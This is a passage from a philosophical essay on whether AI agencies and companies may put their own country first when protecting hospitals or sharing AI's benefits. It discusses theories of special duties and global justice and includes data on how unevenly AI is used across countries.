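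Computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mostly from customs records, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

The present situation is therefore much closer to the case with two protectors. Microsoft's seven countries are fewer than one in twenty of the world's countries. Although they include China and the United States, roughly three-quarters of people live in countries that host no leading developer.

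A country can still protect its hospitals without building a leading model, by buying access to one or downloading one. Stanford HAI found that models anyone may download and use without restriction were the second most common type of release among notable models in 2025. A system 11 months behind the best may find most of the flaws that the best system could find a year ago. That may be enough against ordinary criminals, though not against attackers with the newest system. If good models and the computing power to run them spread, more countries will have a capable protector, and the case for home priority will strengthen.

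### Who appointed the company?

Goodin's lifeguard has her special duty because somebody appointed her, not because she has the skills that made her a good choice. History, convention and law have given states responsibility for their citizens, and a government agency receives part of that responsibility through its mandate. Having offices in San Francisco doesn't make an AI company the protector of Americans, because nobody has assigned it that role.

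The company is more like a strong swimmer on the beach, who can usually leave rescues to a lifeguard on duty. If there is no lifeguard, the swimmer shares the general duty to help, but that duty doesn't require her to rescue people from her own town first. A government could give the company a special duty by contracting with it to defend the country's hospitals.

Dividing up duties can also give people an excuse to do nothing. Goodin worries that onlookers will watch a lifeguard fail and not help, because rescuing people is her job. He therefore thinks a good system must also specify who has to act when the first protector fails. Without such a rule, an AI company and governments could each leave the protection of a hospital in Accra to the other.

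### Local knowledge

Institutions often know more about the people near them. Singer (2004) thinks we owe a distant stranger as much help as a neighbour's child, but he accepts that distance can, depending on the circumstances, make us less certain that help will reach the right person and do her good.

Even when one patch works in both Ohio and Accra, someone in Accra has to know which machines are too old for it and when each ward can go offline. That is a good reason to work with Ghanaian staff and train them, but not to leave their hospital until last.

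Governments don't always know their own people well either. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) points out that household surveys in poorer countries typically cover between 0.001% and 0.01% of the population, so officials have to guess who is poor from signs such as what a house is made of. The study estimates that cash transfers based on such signs could cut extreme poverty from 13% to 1% in 34 countries for $211 billion a year, about four times what the same help would cost with perfect information. In Togo, replacing the survey data with satellite images raised the cost by 18%, which suggests that people far away can overcome some of this ignorance.

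### Accountability

Institutions also tend to serve people better when those people can hold them to account. *Nationalism in New Zealand Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a nationalist view that justice works best inside a state because its government answers directly to its citizens. Patients can complain to their senator if an American agency neglects a hospital in Ohio, but officials in Washington may go years without having to explain the agency's bad work in Accra.

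This is a good argument for every country having its own protector. But when few countries have one, the people who control the AI system don't answer to the patients. Ghana's health minister has to face Ghanaian voters but can't decide whom an American system protects. Putting American hospitals first doesn't make anyone more accountable to patients in Accra. Giving the minister access to the system, or a contract she can enforce, would help more.

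Accountability gives a company even less reason to put its home country first. Voters in Ohio can't remove its directors, although they can press politicians to regulate it. A hospital in Accra that pays for the company's service and can sue if the service fails may have more power over the company than an Ohio hospital that isn't a customer.

### Would people pay to protect foreigners?

The last indirect argument is about motivation. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that wider benevolence grows out of affection for the people close to us. Without that affection, he wrote, there would be only "a very feeble counterpoise to self-love".

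Suppose taxpayers would fund a hundred repairs a year for hospitals at home, but only thirty if the agency sent its engineers wherever the danger was greatest. Home priority might protect more patients in total. A mixed rule might do even better if taxpayers would fund ninety repairs, including twenty abroad. The strength of this argument for home priority therefore depends on what people are willing to pay for.

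Recent surveys suggest that many people are willing to give up money to help foreigners. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports a survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries and further surveys of 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. The five-country surveys described a scheme to cap carbon emissions, sell permits to polluters and use the money to fund a basic income for people worldwide. Respondents were told what the scheme would cost them and that a typical person in their country would lose money. Still, 76% of European respondents and 54% of American respondents supported it.

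To test whether people meant what they said, the researchers also asked some respondents to sign a petition and told them that the head of state's office would receive the results. Support fell by 7 percentage points in Europe and hardly changed in the United States. But when Americans first read six arguments against the scheme and three for it, support was 11 points lower.

Support for foreign aid was more conditional. Fabre and colleagues found that 62% of people wanted their country to give more, but only 17% wanted this without conditions. Among those who set conditions, 73% wanted to be sure the money would reach people in need, and 48% wanted other rich countries to give more too.

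Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, surveyed 12,001 people in eleven countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Among those who weren't indifferent, majorities in every country accepted nearly all the global policies he tested. For example, 74% accepted a wealth tax that would send 30% of its revenue to low-income countries, and 68% still accepted it if only some countries took part. Asked whose interests they defend when they vote, 45% of people chose all humans or all sentient beings and 32% chose their fellow citizens.

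However, few respondents raised global inequality before the survey mentioned it. Fabre also asked them to divide the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses. On average they gave 17.5% to public services in low-income countries, slightly less than the 20% that an equal split would give.

People may also say they support aid and then vote for governments that cut it. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* reproduces results from an early 2026 survey of 14,150 people in 18 countries by the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone. In the nine countries that belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, 73.5% supported rich countries giving 0.5% of their GDP in aid, and 59.5% said they would give 0.5% of their own income if the same contribution from everyone in rich countries would end extreme poverty. Yet aid from OECD donors has fallen sharply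 since 2023, particularly from the United States.

These surveys are good evidence against the claim that people will pay only for their compatriots. They are weaker evidence about AI, because someone who would pay a small tax to help poor people abroad may still object if her local hospital has to wait for repairs. The conditions people attach to aid suggest that an agency would keep more public support if it could show which foreign hospitals it had repaired and if other governments helped too. A company has less reason to worry about taxpayers, because much of its money may come from customers abroad.

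### Is the bond between compatriots just a convenience?

Defenders of associative duties object that these arguments miss the point of being compatriots. Suppose a man looks after his sick sister only because research shows that siblings are efficient carers. She might be grateful for his help and still feel hurt. People who have rebuilt a town together after a flood might be just as unhappy to hear that they owe each other help only because it is administratively convenient.

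One reply separates people's motives from the justification for having them. The philosopher Peter Railton, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that even a consequentialist has reason to become someone who acts from affection, because loving relationships do so much good. The brother can then bring soup out of love. But he will sometimes help his sister when helping a stranger would have done slightly more good. On Railton's view, he acts wrongly in those cases, although he was right to become someone who does so. Most people don't think a loving brother does anything wrong in such cases.

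Goodin's reply is simpler because he is writing about compatriots. He thinks arguments from personal attachment are strong for family and friends but very weak for people who share only a nationality. He allows that national feeling can be a reason to draw borders so that people live with others they feel close to, but he denies that it creates duties to compatriots.

Critics have objected that Goodin's theory implies that a poor country should become a colony of a rich one that could look after its people better. Goodin answers that this would follow only if the people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power truly served them. He thinks the suggestion sounds absurd because we doubt that both conditions would hold.

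The complaint is weaker still against an agency. A woman may want her brother to love her, but she mainly wants the health department to be reliable, and a settled assignment can make it so. The two sides still disagree about some cases, including the earlier choice between a home hospital and a larger foreign one in the same danger. Under Goodin's rule, the agency should repair the home hospital if the foreign one has another capable protector. If the foreign hospital has nobody else to turn to, the rule gives no reason to prefer the home hospital, and the agency should repair the foreign one because it has 2,000 more patients. Someone who shares Andrew Mason's view of citizenship would still give the home patients some extra weight, and would have to say whether that justified leaving 2,000 more people in danger.

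## Why might the benefits of advanced AI be owed to everyone?

The Central Claim of *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who did nothing to create them. If that is right, a patient in Accra has a claim to benefit from an AI system wherever its developer is. The paper starts with the technology, whereas people who argue for home priority usually start with what an institution owes its own country and then ask what that leaves for foreigners.

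In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They hid the instrument for more than three generations to protect their business, and it came into general use only after a Flemish surgeon published his own design in 1723. By contrast, when a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt in 1959, the company let other carmakers use the patent for free. The design has probably saved at least 250,000 lives in the United States alone.

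The Central Claim covers technologies that change many parts of life and could do enormous good, as electricity did. To benefit materially, a person has to be able to use the goods or services. About two billion people have no internet access, so they can't yet benefit from a free chatbot. But people can also benefit indirectly, for instance when a clinic uses a model or a government pays out money raised from AI profits.

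Both authors work at Google DeepMind, though they say the views are their own. The claim would bind their employer, so self-interest probably doesn't explain it. But it is fairly lenient in one respect, because a company could sometimes satisfy it just by selling its products widely at a price that doesn't exclude many people.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments that the benefits of advanced AI are owed to everyone, and they don't rest the claim on any one of them. They leave open how much priority an institution may still give to its own country, and the answer depends on the argument.

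### Human rights and essential goods

The human rights argument needs only the modest view that everyone has a right to what a minimally decent life requires, such as food, shelter, health care and education. If a technology is the only or best feasible way to secure these goods, people who lack them have a claim to benefit from it. During an epidemic, for example, patients' need for a drug can override its maker's right to exclusive control.

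The main objection is that few people need AI to live decently. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh largely accept this for present systems, but reply that people can gain new rights as technology makes more things possible. For example, nobody had a right to antibiotics before anyone had discovered them. Some patients may already need AI to keep their hospitals secure. If only an AI system can find a flaw that would let criminals shut down intensive care, the patients' right to health gives them a claim to have it repaired.

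This claim covers only what people need for a decent life, so it sets a minimum for everyone and allows institutions to favor their compatriots above it. If every hospital were safe, an institution could give its compatriots all the further benefits of its AI system without violating anyone's human rights. In the present world the minimum is demanding, because an institution would have to deal with life-threatening flaws abroad before minor ones at home. If a home hospital and a foreign one face the same danger, their patients have the same right, and the choice between them depends on who has the duty to protect each hospital.

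### How duties reach companies when states fail

Governments usually have primary responsibility for human rights. The philosopher O'Neill, in *Agents of Justice*, points out that theories of global justice often treat states as the main agents and everyone else as just following the states' rules, an approach that works badly when a state is unjust or weak. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two ways a company can then acquire duties.

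On an institutional view, states have the duty first. If Ghana's government can't protect a hospital, the duty passes to whoever is best able to help, which could be a richer state or a company with a suitable AI system. On an interactional view, everyone, including companies, has the duty from the start, but each has some freedom over how to carry it out. A company should do its fair share, and it may have to do more if others do nothing.

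In *Human Rights, the Political View, and Transnational Corporations*, Valentini sets out a view on which being able to help isn't enough to create a primary duty. Bill Gates could probably pay for food, shelter and sanitation in a poor village, but few people would say that he violates the villagers' human rights if he doesn't. They would say it of a government that could provide these things but neglected to. A government claims the right to rule the villagers and to keep outsiders from interfering, and it can justify those privileges only by looking after the villagers. A company acquires a similar duty if it has such privileges in practice. Otherwise it has only a back-up duty, like a stranger who must help a neglected child if the burden is reasonable but needn't do all that a parent should.

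This gives an agency a reason to choose the home hospital when both hospitals face the same danger, because the agency acts for a state with a primary duty to the patients there. An AI company doesn't act for such a state, whether the patients are in Ohio or in Accra. Its back-up duties are to people whose own governments can't or won't protect them. If the company is in a rich country, these people mostly live abroad, so the duties that pass to it in this way often favour foreigners.

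Williams (2018), in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, also thinks ability alone is too weak a basis for assigning duties. Relying on it would burden someone who had saved carefully and excuse someone who had wasted his money. And because almost every organisation can contribute something, ability wouldn't single out who has to act. He imagines people outside a burning building. A firefighter should go in first because it is his job, and if there is no firefighter, we would look for the strongest person. But we would also push forward whoever started the fire, unless she was in a wheelchair and couldn't carry anybody out.

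Williams concludes that when deciding who should remedy an injustice, having helped to cause it should count alongside the ability to remedy it. If criminals use a company's model to attack hospitals, the company should therefore be expected to help before others who are equally able, whichever countries the hospitals are in.

It is less clear how much a company must do once the duty to help falls to it. *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes* (2015), which concerns the AIDS crisis in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes a minimum for firms with a unique ability to help. Such a firm should spend at least the largest of four sums: its own latest annual spending on social initiatives, the five-year trend in that spending, its industry's average and the national average. This gives managers a definite figure, but the figure depends on what companies already give,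 not on how many people are in danger. An AI company could spend the minimum and still leave most of the exposed hospitals unprotected.

### Doing great good at little cost

The second argument appeals to beneficence, the duty to do good for others. Consequentialists hold that people who control a technology must use it to do the most good, and that favoring compatriots is at best a useful rule for doing so. Since many philosophers find this too demanding, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a weaker principle, that we ought to do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice from us.

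Anyone who can help has this duty, and it doesn't end when people have the essentials. If a company could improve schools in a fairly comfortable country for almost nothing, it would still have a reason to do so.

One objection is that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that a cost can be minor relative to the gains it makes possible. But suppose a company could create $1,000 billion of benefits abroad by giving up $20 billion. That is only 2% of the gain, yet it might be all the company's profit. The weaker principle is widely acceptable because it requires only small sacrifices, and it loses that advantage if $20 billion can count as minor. The philosopher Richard Miller holds that the absolute cost always matters. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think his view needs more scrutiny, and add that well-designed institutions could spread the benefits and still reward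 developers.

If "minor" has its ordinary meaning, beneficence limits priority for compatriots in only some cases. It requires an agency to send a finished patch to every foreign hospital that needs one, but not to repair a foreign hospital first when that would leave patients at home in danger, because endangering them is not a minor sacrifice.

### The accident of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a rich country. Many people think it is unfair to be worse off than others through no fault of your own, and nobody is at fault for where they are born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that this unfairness gives more fortunate people a responsibility to reduce it. Technology has been one of the main causes of differences in wealth between countries, so the people who control it are well placed to help.

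In some versions of the argument, states have this responsibility, and in others companies and individuals share it directly. The argument gives worse-off people a claim to more as long as unchosen differences in people's prospects remain, even if none of them is poor in absolute terms.

One objection is that rich countries could simply transfer money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that they could, but reply that these countries aren't doing so on anything like the necessary scale. Access to technology also affects what opportunities people have later. A deeper objection is that unfairness doesn't always create a duty. It may be bad luck that one child can sing and another can't, without anybody owing the second child compensation. Followers of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick might say the same about birthplace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't think they can persuade everyone on this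 point, which is one reason they offer other arguments.

If this argument succeeds, it conflicts with home priority more directly than the others do. Someone who objects to birthplace deciding people's prospects can't easily justify giving people in a rich country an extra share because they live there. But a Ghanaian agency that used its AI system for Ghanaian hospitals first would usually narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, so the argument could support its home priority. The argument could also support helping someone born into a poor family in Ohio before someone born into a rich one in Accra, since both were born into their circumstances by chance.

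### What the world has contributed to AI

Modern AI depends on centuries of other people's work, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance the "global tree of knowledge" and argue that companies that profit from it should give something back. Science depends on a norm that people who use shared knowledge also add to it. Publishing research is the usual way to contribute, but a company could provide useful services instead if publication would help attackers.

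Nozick objects that people owe nothing for benefits they never asked for. This objection is weak here because, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out, AI companies gather knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it.

A related argument is based on what people contribute to AI now. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, observe that low- and middle-income countries supply many of the minerals and much of the labour for AI, and that some of this work is badly paid and traumatic. They warn that people in these countries may miss out on the benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh appeal to the idea that everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back from it.

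A company could answer that it has already paid these people, so a mining contract leaves no more of a debt than a defence contract does. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that the payments have been fair. Their doubt is reasonable for a miner who took a low wage because she had no alternative, but the natural remedy is to pay her more, not to benefit everyone in the world.

It is also doubtful that everyone contributes to advanced AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention fishers, young children and people on remote islands as possible exceptions. They suggest that humanity may own the earth's resources in common, in which case even the islanders could claim a return on the minerals in a data centre. If it does not, they argue that sharing with everyone is still the best practical course, because nobody can trace each person's contribution. This is a sensible way to avoid leaving out contributors, but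 the argument supports a modest share for everyone better than a large one.

Whoever uses the common stock has a duty to share the benefits, and the duty grows with what they gain. A group that contributed more can claim more, so American taxpayers might deserve a larger share if they paid for more of the research. But the extra share would depend on what people contributed, not where they live. A foreign worker who labelled training data would have a stronger claim to it than an American who had no part in the project.

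### The rules of the world economy

Like Valentini in her work on coercion, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that principles of justice apply to the world economy as well as within states. People cooperate across borders on a huge scale, treaties and sanctions enforce the rules, and few can escape the effects.

Philosophers disagree about whether the world economy should be held to standards as strict as those for a state. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the world economy fails even weaker standards. About 650 million people go hungry, and some trade rules protect industries in rich countries while destabilising industries in poor ones.

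Rich states have the main responsibility to change this, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that AI companies have some too, because they benefit from global supply chains and have an unusual power to improve living standards when states don't act. The philosopher Iris Marion Young held that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, and that more powerful participants may have a larger share.

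Arguments of this kind depend on how closely countries are connected. Charles Beitz, who developed an early version, accepted that a small trade in apples and pears wouldn't make two countries subject to a common principle of economic equality. In *Cosmopolitanism and Justice*, Caney (2009) objects that nobody has said how much trade would be enough, or which principle applies below that level. He also doubts that unjust rules account for all global poverty. Corrupt governments, malaria and being landlocked also keep people poor, so some people would still need help even if the rules were fair.

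The claim lasts as long as the injustice does. During that time, it gives an institution a reason to put the victims of unfair rules first, and some of them live in rich countries. After that, the institution's duties depend on what justice between countries requires. If justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone, an institution could favour its compatriots once it had done its part. If it requires equal opportunities, the institution would be much less free to favour them.

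### A share for everyone or equal shares?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh deny that anyone has a moral claim to exclusive benefit from advanced technology. They conclude only that everyone is owed something significant, and they accept that some people may be owed more than others.

In the earlier example, AI added $1,000 billion a year to the world's income, and people outside the home country received $1.25 each, which is too little to be significant. If the 8 billion people abroad instead received $60 each, or $480 billion in total, the 300 million people at home would share the other $520 billion. For someone who lives on $3 a day, $60 is twenty days' income, so this division might well satisfy the Central Claim. People at home would still receive about $1,730 each, almost 29 times as much as people abroad.

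Equal shares would give everyone about $120. The Central Claim doesn't require equal shares, but it doesn't justify the extra $1,610 for people at home either. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend larger shares for people who contributed effort, skill or investment. A larger share for all compatriots needs a separate argument, such as one from citizenship or from a fair return on taxes. That argument could be compatible with Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's, because they claim only a pro tanto entitlement.

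These arguments leave open how an institution should deliver the benefits. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three methods: sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the money from those systems. An institution could therefore give foreigners their share without giving them access to a dangerous model.

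A share of the benefits is also different from a say in decisions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably have a right to a say over many advanced technologies, but they don't argue for it. The omission matters because, as Dennis and colleagues warn, powerful countries could use benefits to put pressure on weaker ones. Suppose a company protects all of Ghana's hospitals free of charge, and its home government can order it to stop whenever Ghana votes against that government's wishes at the United Nations. Patients would benefit significantly, but they could lose the protection at any time for reasons that have nothing to do with them.

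### Caney's stricter view

Caney thinks that nationality should make no difference to what people are entitled to. Someone can reasonably ask for more because she is in great need, has worked hard or has cleaned the sewers, but not because she is Swedish. He compares nationality to class and ethnicity, which most people agree should not reduce anyone's opportunities.

David Miller's point that an unchosen feature can still be relevant also counts against this comparison. *Against Global Egalitarianism* (Miller 2005) gives the example of people born with a disability, who almost everyone agrees should receive extra resources. Caney replies that his principle allows different treatment, as long as nobody faces worse opportunities because of her nationality. Extra help for a disabled person removes an unchosen disadvantage, whereas home priority can create one.

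This answers the objection about disability, but the argument still assumes that entitlements depend on facts about individuals, such as need and effort. A daughter can claim more of her father's time than other children can, even if she is no needier or harder-working. Someone who thinks compatriots have a morally important relationship will say they have claims of this sort too. So Caney's view is only as strong as the case that compatriots have no such relationship.

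Caney also thinks people can owe each other justice without having anything to do with each other. He imagines a poor island beyond dangerous waters. We have never traded with the islanders or affected them in any way, but we can see them through telescopes and could end their poverty without unreasonable sacrifice. He thinks we have duties of justice to them. Most people would probably agree that we should help, but that doesn't show that we owe the islanders the same opportunities we have, because someone who believes only in a duty to relieve poverty would also say we should help.

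Caney's view still leaves an agency some special duties, because he separates what people are entitled to from who has to provide it. A state could have a special duty to protect its own citizens' entitlements, much as in Goodin's theory of assigned responsibility, provided that those entitlements were no larger than anyone else's. An American agency could then focus on American hospitals, but only under an arrangement that gave patients in Ghana equally good prospects. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's conclusion would allow patients in Ghana to have worse prospects, as long as they received something significant.

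### Duties of aid without duties of equality

Miller accepts substantial duties to foreigners. He thinks justice requires respect for basic human rights everywhere, an end to the exploitation of vulnerable people, and a chance for every community to govern itself and achieve justice within its borders. He denies that justice requires people in different countries to have equal opportunities or resources.

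Miller argues that owing more to some people than to others is compatible with valuing everyone equally. If a child goes missing, it is equally bad whoever she is, and the police should search equally hard for every child. Her father should still spend all his time looking for her, while a man in a distant town need only tell the police anything he knows. A government agency resembles the police more than the father, at least in how it should treat the people it serves. Miller would say that those people are its own citizens, but the example doesn't establish that.

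Miller also doubts that anyone can define equality between countries. A village with a football pitch and one with a tennis court have roughly equal opportunities, but a village with a school and one with a church don't. People in a single country mostly agree on which goods can replace which, but people across the world don't. If AI gives one country better medicine and another better schools, it is hard to say which has benefited more. This is a serious problem for equal shares of everything, but a smaller one for equal shares of money or of repairs to hospital software. Miller allows that the extreme cases are clear, since people in Niger have fewer basic opportunities than people in France.

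His other main argument is that equality would leave countries unable to govern themselves. Even if they all started with the same opportunities, different policies would soon make them unequal, and only a central authority that made most of the decisions could prevent that. Caney replies that global rules could help the worst-off people and still leave countries free to make their own choices. He also thinks it unfair for people to suffer from decisions they opposed or had no part in. His reply is especially plausible for AI, because most countries that lack a leading developer don't lack one as a result of their voters' choices. Respect for those choices therefore can't justify the whole gap between countries.

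The disagreement may be smaller in practice than it looks. Miller worries about large inequalities because they turn into inequalities of power, which let rich countries and companies impose unfair terms on everyone else. He could accept Americans gaining much more from AI than Ghanaians did, provided that Ghanaians had their basic rights and could run their own country. But he would object if American control of AI systems meant that Ghana could keep its hospitals open only by accepting whatever terms it was offered.

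## Does favouring compatriots wrong people who are already worse off?

When rich people owe each other special help, most of that help goes to people who already have plenty. In Miller's example, a father may spend all his time searching for his own missing daughter. A rich father can also hire a helicopter, while a poor father can only search on foot. In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Scheffler (1995) calls the complaint about this the distributive objection. Unlike the voluntarist objection, which concerns people bound by duties they never chose, it concerns the people left outside the group.

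### Two pumps and a bucket

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl live on the same road and have no special ties. Anna and Ben each own a pump, and Carl owns a bucket. Each owes the other two the same help. If Ben's and Carl's cellars flood on the same night and Anna has time to pump out only one, she might toss a coin.

Then Anna and Ben become close friends. Anna now has to go to Ben first, so Carl has lost his even chance although he did nothing. Yet Carl still owes Anna and Ben as much as he did before, because he has no friend to put first.

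Anna and Ben already had more money than Carl, and the duties that come with their new friendship give them a further advantage. Carl could befriend Dora, who is as poor as he is, but he would only gain first claim on her bucket, while Ben has first claim on Anna's pump. Scheffler therefore thinks the objection persists even if poor people form groups of their own. Hospitals in Ohio and Accra can each make claims on their own government, but of the two, only the US government has a leading AI system to call on.

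The objection applies whether or not being born poor is itself unfair. It also applies to duties that people choose to take on, since Carl would lose just as much if Anna and Ben had signed a contract to pump out each other's cellars first. This matters for companies, which probably have no associative duties to compatriots but can sign contracts. If an AI company agrees to serve hospitals in its home country first, it can't justify making a needier foreign hospital wait just by citing that agreement.

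Scheffler thinks most of us accept such duties as well as the principle of equality behind the objection, and that the two really conflict. He doesn't conclude that the duties are an illusion.

### Does Carl have a complaint?

Seth Lazar argues in *Do Associative Duties Really Not Matter?* that the objection wrongly treats duties as goods to share out, like money. Anna's duty not to kill Ben comes from the importance of Ben's life, not from a fair distribution of duties. People can also end up worse off without having a moral complaint, as when a shopkeeper loses customers to a cheaper rival. On Lazar's view, Carl has a complaint only if Anna denies him something he is entitled to. If her duty to Ben outweighs her duty to Carl, Carl wasn't entitled to her help that night.

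But Carl disputes this. He can accept that Anna owes Ben something extra and still deny that it is enough, given that Ben has his own pump. Lazar also grants that if Carl keeps losing out, his need will probably become more urgent and the duty to help him stronger. A foreign hospital that an agency leaves off its list every year is in a similar position, because the danger to it grows even if each decision looks harmless.

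Another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, has argued that the two kinds of duty needn't conflict, because people may have to pass on what their associates give them. Lazar illustrates this with four people, one of whom has 8 units of wealth while the others have none. If the rich one first shares equally with her associate, they have 4 each. Both then owe equal shares to the other two, so everyone ends up with 2.

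This works for things that people can pass on. An Ohio hospital that receives a software patch from an agency can send it to Accra the same day, but it can't pass on the help that engineers gave during a week in its wards. Lazar makes a similar point about parents' care, which a child can't pass on to someone else.

### Are duties to compatriots just an addition?

Seglow considers three replies to the objection, all of them about countries. One is that poor countries rarely become rich through gifts, and that fairer trade, debt cancellation, better schools and better government matter more. A rich country could therefore support these and still spend more per person on its own citizens. Seglow thinks this is only partly right, because cancelling a debt costs money and reforming trade rules takes time that ministers could have spent on problems at home.

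The second reply is that duties to compatriots are additional. As Pogge puts it, a special relationship can increase what we owe our associates but can't reduce what we owe everyone else. Anna would do everything for Carl that she would have done if she had never met Ben, and then something more for Ben. Scheffler answers that this still lets Ben claim more than Carl, which is what the objection is about. Seglow is not persuaded, because if Carl receives everything justice requires, it is hard to see why Anna wrongs him by doing Ben an extra favour.

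Seglow's own doubt about the second reply concerns how much justice requires. Justice is non-comparative if it requires only that everyone reach a fixed standard, such as a decent life, and comparative if what one person should have depends on what others have.

Suppose a rich country and a poor country each have a million people. Each person receives health care worth $5,000 a year in the rich country and $100 a year in the poor one. An institution in the rich country can provide AI services worth $1 billion a year.

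- If justice requires only a decent minimum of $400, the institution can meet it by spending $300 million abroad. It then has $700 million left for its compatriots.
- If justice requires the gap to be as small as possible, the whole $1 billion should go abroad. Even then, people there would receive only $1,100 worth of care, less than a quarter of what people in the rich country have.

On the comparative view, the institution may owe its compatriots more in principle, but it has no money left to give them. On the non-comparative view, it has plenty left, but spending it at home widens the gap between the two countries from $4,900 to $5,300 per person, which was the objection. Seglow concludes that the second reply probably fails on either view. Blake and Nagel needn't accept the argument about the non-comparative view, because they hold that inequality between countries isn't unjust in itself.

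Seglow defends the third reply. He thinks duties between citizens serve two values, civic community and democracy, which citizens promote when they fund a health service, vote and monitor their government. None of this requires them to be better off than people elsewhere. If two countries traded fairly and neither was much richer, the citizens of each could devote most of their effort to their own country without wronging the other.

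Seglow thinks that in the present world, duties of global justice outweigh these civic duties but don't cancel them, just as someone who stops to give first aid after a road accident still has a reason to go straight home. This view is plausible, and it gives an agency a lasting reason to keep its country's health service working. But it doesn't justify putting compatriots first by fixing minor flaws at home while hospitals abroad are in serious danger.

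### Does equality decide which relationships create duties?

Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008) argue in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* that duties of loyalty already presuppose equality. They think Scheffler mislocates the conflict by treating equality and loyalty as separate ideals and looking for a compromise between them.

Their argument starts from the claim that friendship matters because it is part of a good human life. Friendship has value in itself, but that value still depends on the value of the lives it belongs to. As Scheffler accepts, an abusive marriage that ruins the lives of the people in it creates no duties, even if they treasure it. But if everyone has equal worth, Carl's life matters as much as Anna's and Ben's, so we can't justify Anna's duty to Ben by the importance of good lives and then ignore what the duty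 does to Carl's. Equality therefore limits which relationships create duties in the first place. For example, if family life in some society depended on oppressing women, it would to that extent create no duties.

Conflicts remain on this view, but they are conflicts between different goods that everyone should have. Friendship is one of these goods, and freedom from life-threatening poverty is another. If Carl is starving, Anna's duty to Ben may conflict with her duty to Carl. Abizadeh and Gilabert suggest three questions for weighing them:

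- How significant is the bond between Anna and Ben?
- How serious is Carl's situation, and how much less does he have than they do?
- Would Anna only be failing to help Carl, or would she also be harming him?

They also suggest a way to tell when a general duty outweighs a special one and when it stops the special one from arising. A relationship with an immoral basis or purpose creates no special duties, but one that merely gets in the way of helping others does create them, and they must then be weighed against general duties. They aren't entirely consistent about which case a bond among the rich falls under. At one point they say that neglect of the poor prevents such duties from arising, but in their longer argument they accept that the duties arise and then weigh them.

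Seglow agrees with Abizadeh and Gilabert that urgent needs abroad often come first today. But Seglow holds that civic community and democracy keep their value whatever is happening in other countries, so duties to compatriots remain even when more important duties override them. Abizadeh and Gilabert deny that any relationship has value regardless of its effects on others, and conclude that some claims "should not be accommodated at all."

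The difference would matter to an American agency that postponed repairs in Ohio to deal with a worse flaw in Accra. If it had a special duty to the Ohio patients that it couldn't carry out, it would owe them an explanation and should make the repairs as soon as it could. If no special duty ever arose, it would owe them only what it owes anyone. Seglow's account seems better here, because neglecting patients in Accra isn't part of the agency's tie to patients in Ohio. But if a government and an AI company agreed to withhold a model from foreign firms to keep them dependent, the agreement would have an objectionable purpose, and Abizadeh and Gilabert could reasonably say that firms at home had no claim to its benefits.

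### How unevenly has AI spread?

The objection is stronger if people abroad are worse off. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who have used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in a given period. It uses anonymous data from its own software, adjusted for people who use other companies' devices. The 2025 figures come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and the early 2026 figures from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported the latest figures. The Global North is roughly the richer countries, and the Global South the poorer ones.

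| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap in use between the North and the South has grown by more than a quarter, although use rose at almost the same rate in both, by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Someone with a non-comparative view of justice could call this progress because use rose in the South, but someone who cares about the size of the gap could not.

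AI use is below average in some of the least developed countries, where Microsoft found that fewer than one in ten people of working age used it. Microsoft also found that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI. Language matters too, since use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after Microsoft allowed for income and internet access.

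Data from a single company show a wider spread. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index* from September 2025, Singapore's use of the company's model, Claude, was 4.6 times what its working-age population would predict. The figure was 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that a country with 1% higher income per person tended to have 0.7% higher use. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that use was "persistently uneven" between countries, while levels of use in American states were becoming more alike.

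Computing power is even more concentrated than use, with over four-fifths of it in the United States and China by Epoch AI's estimate.

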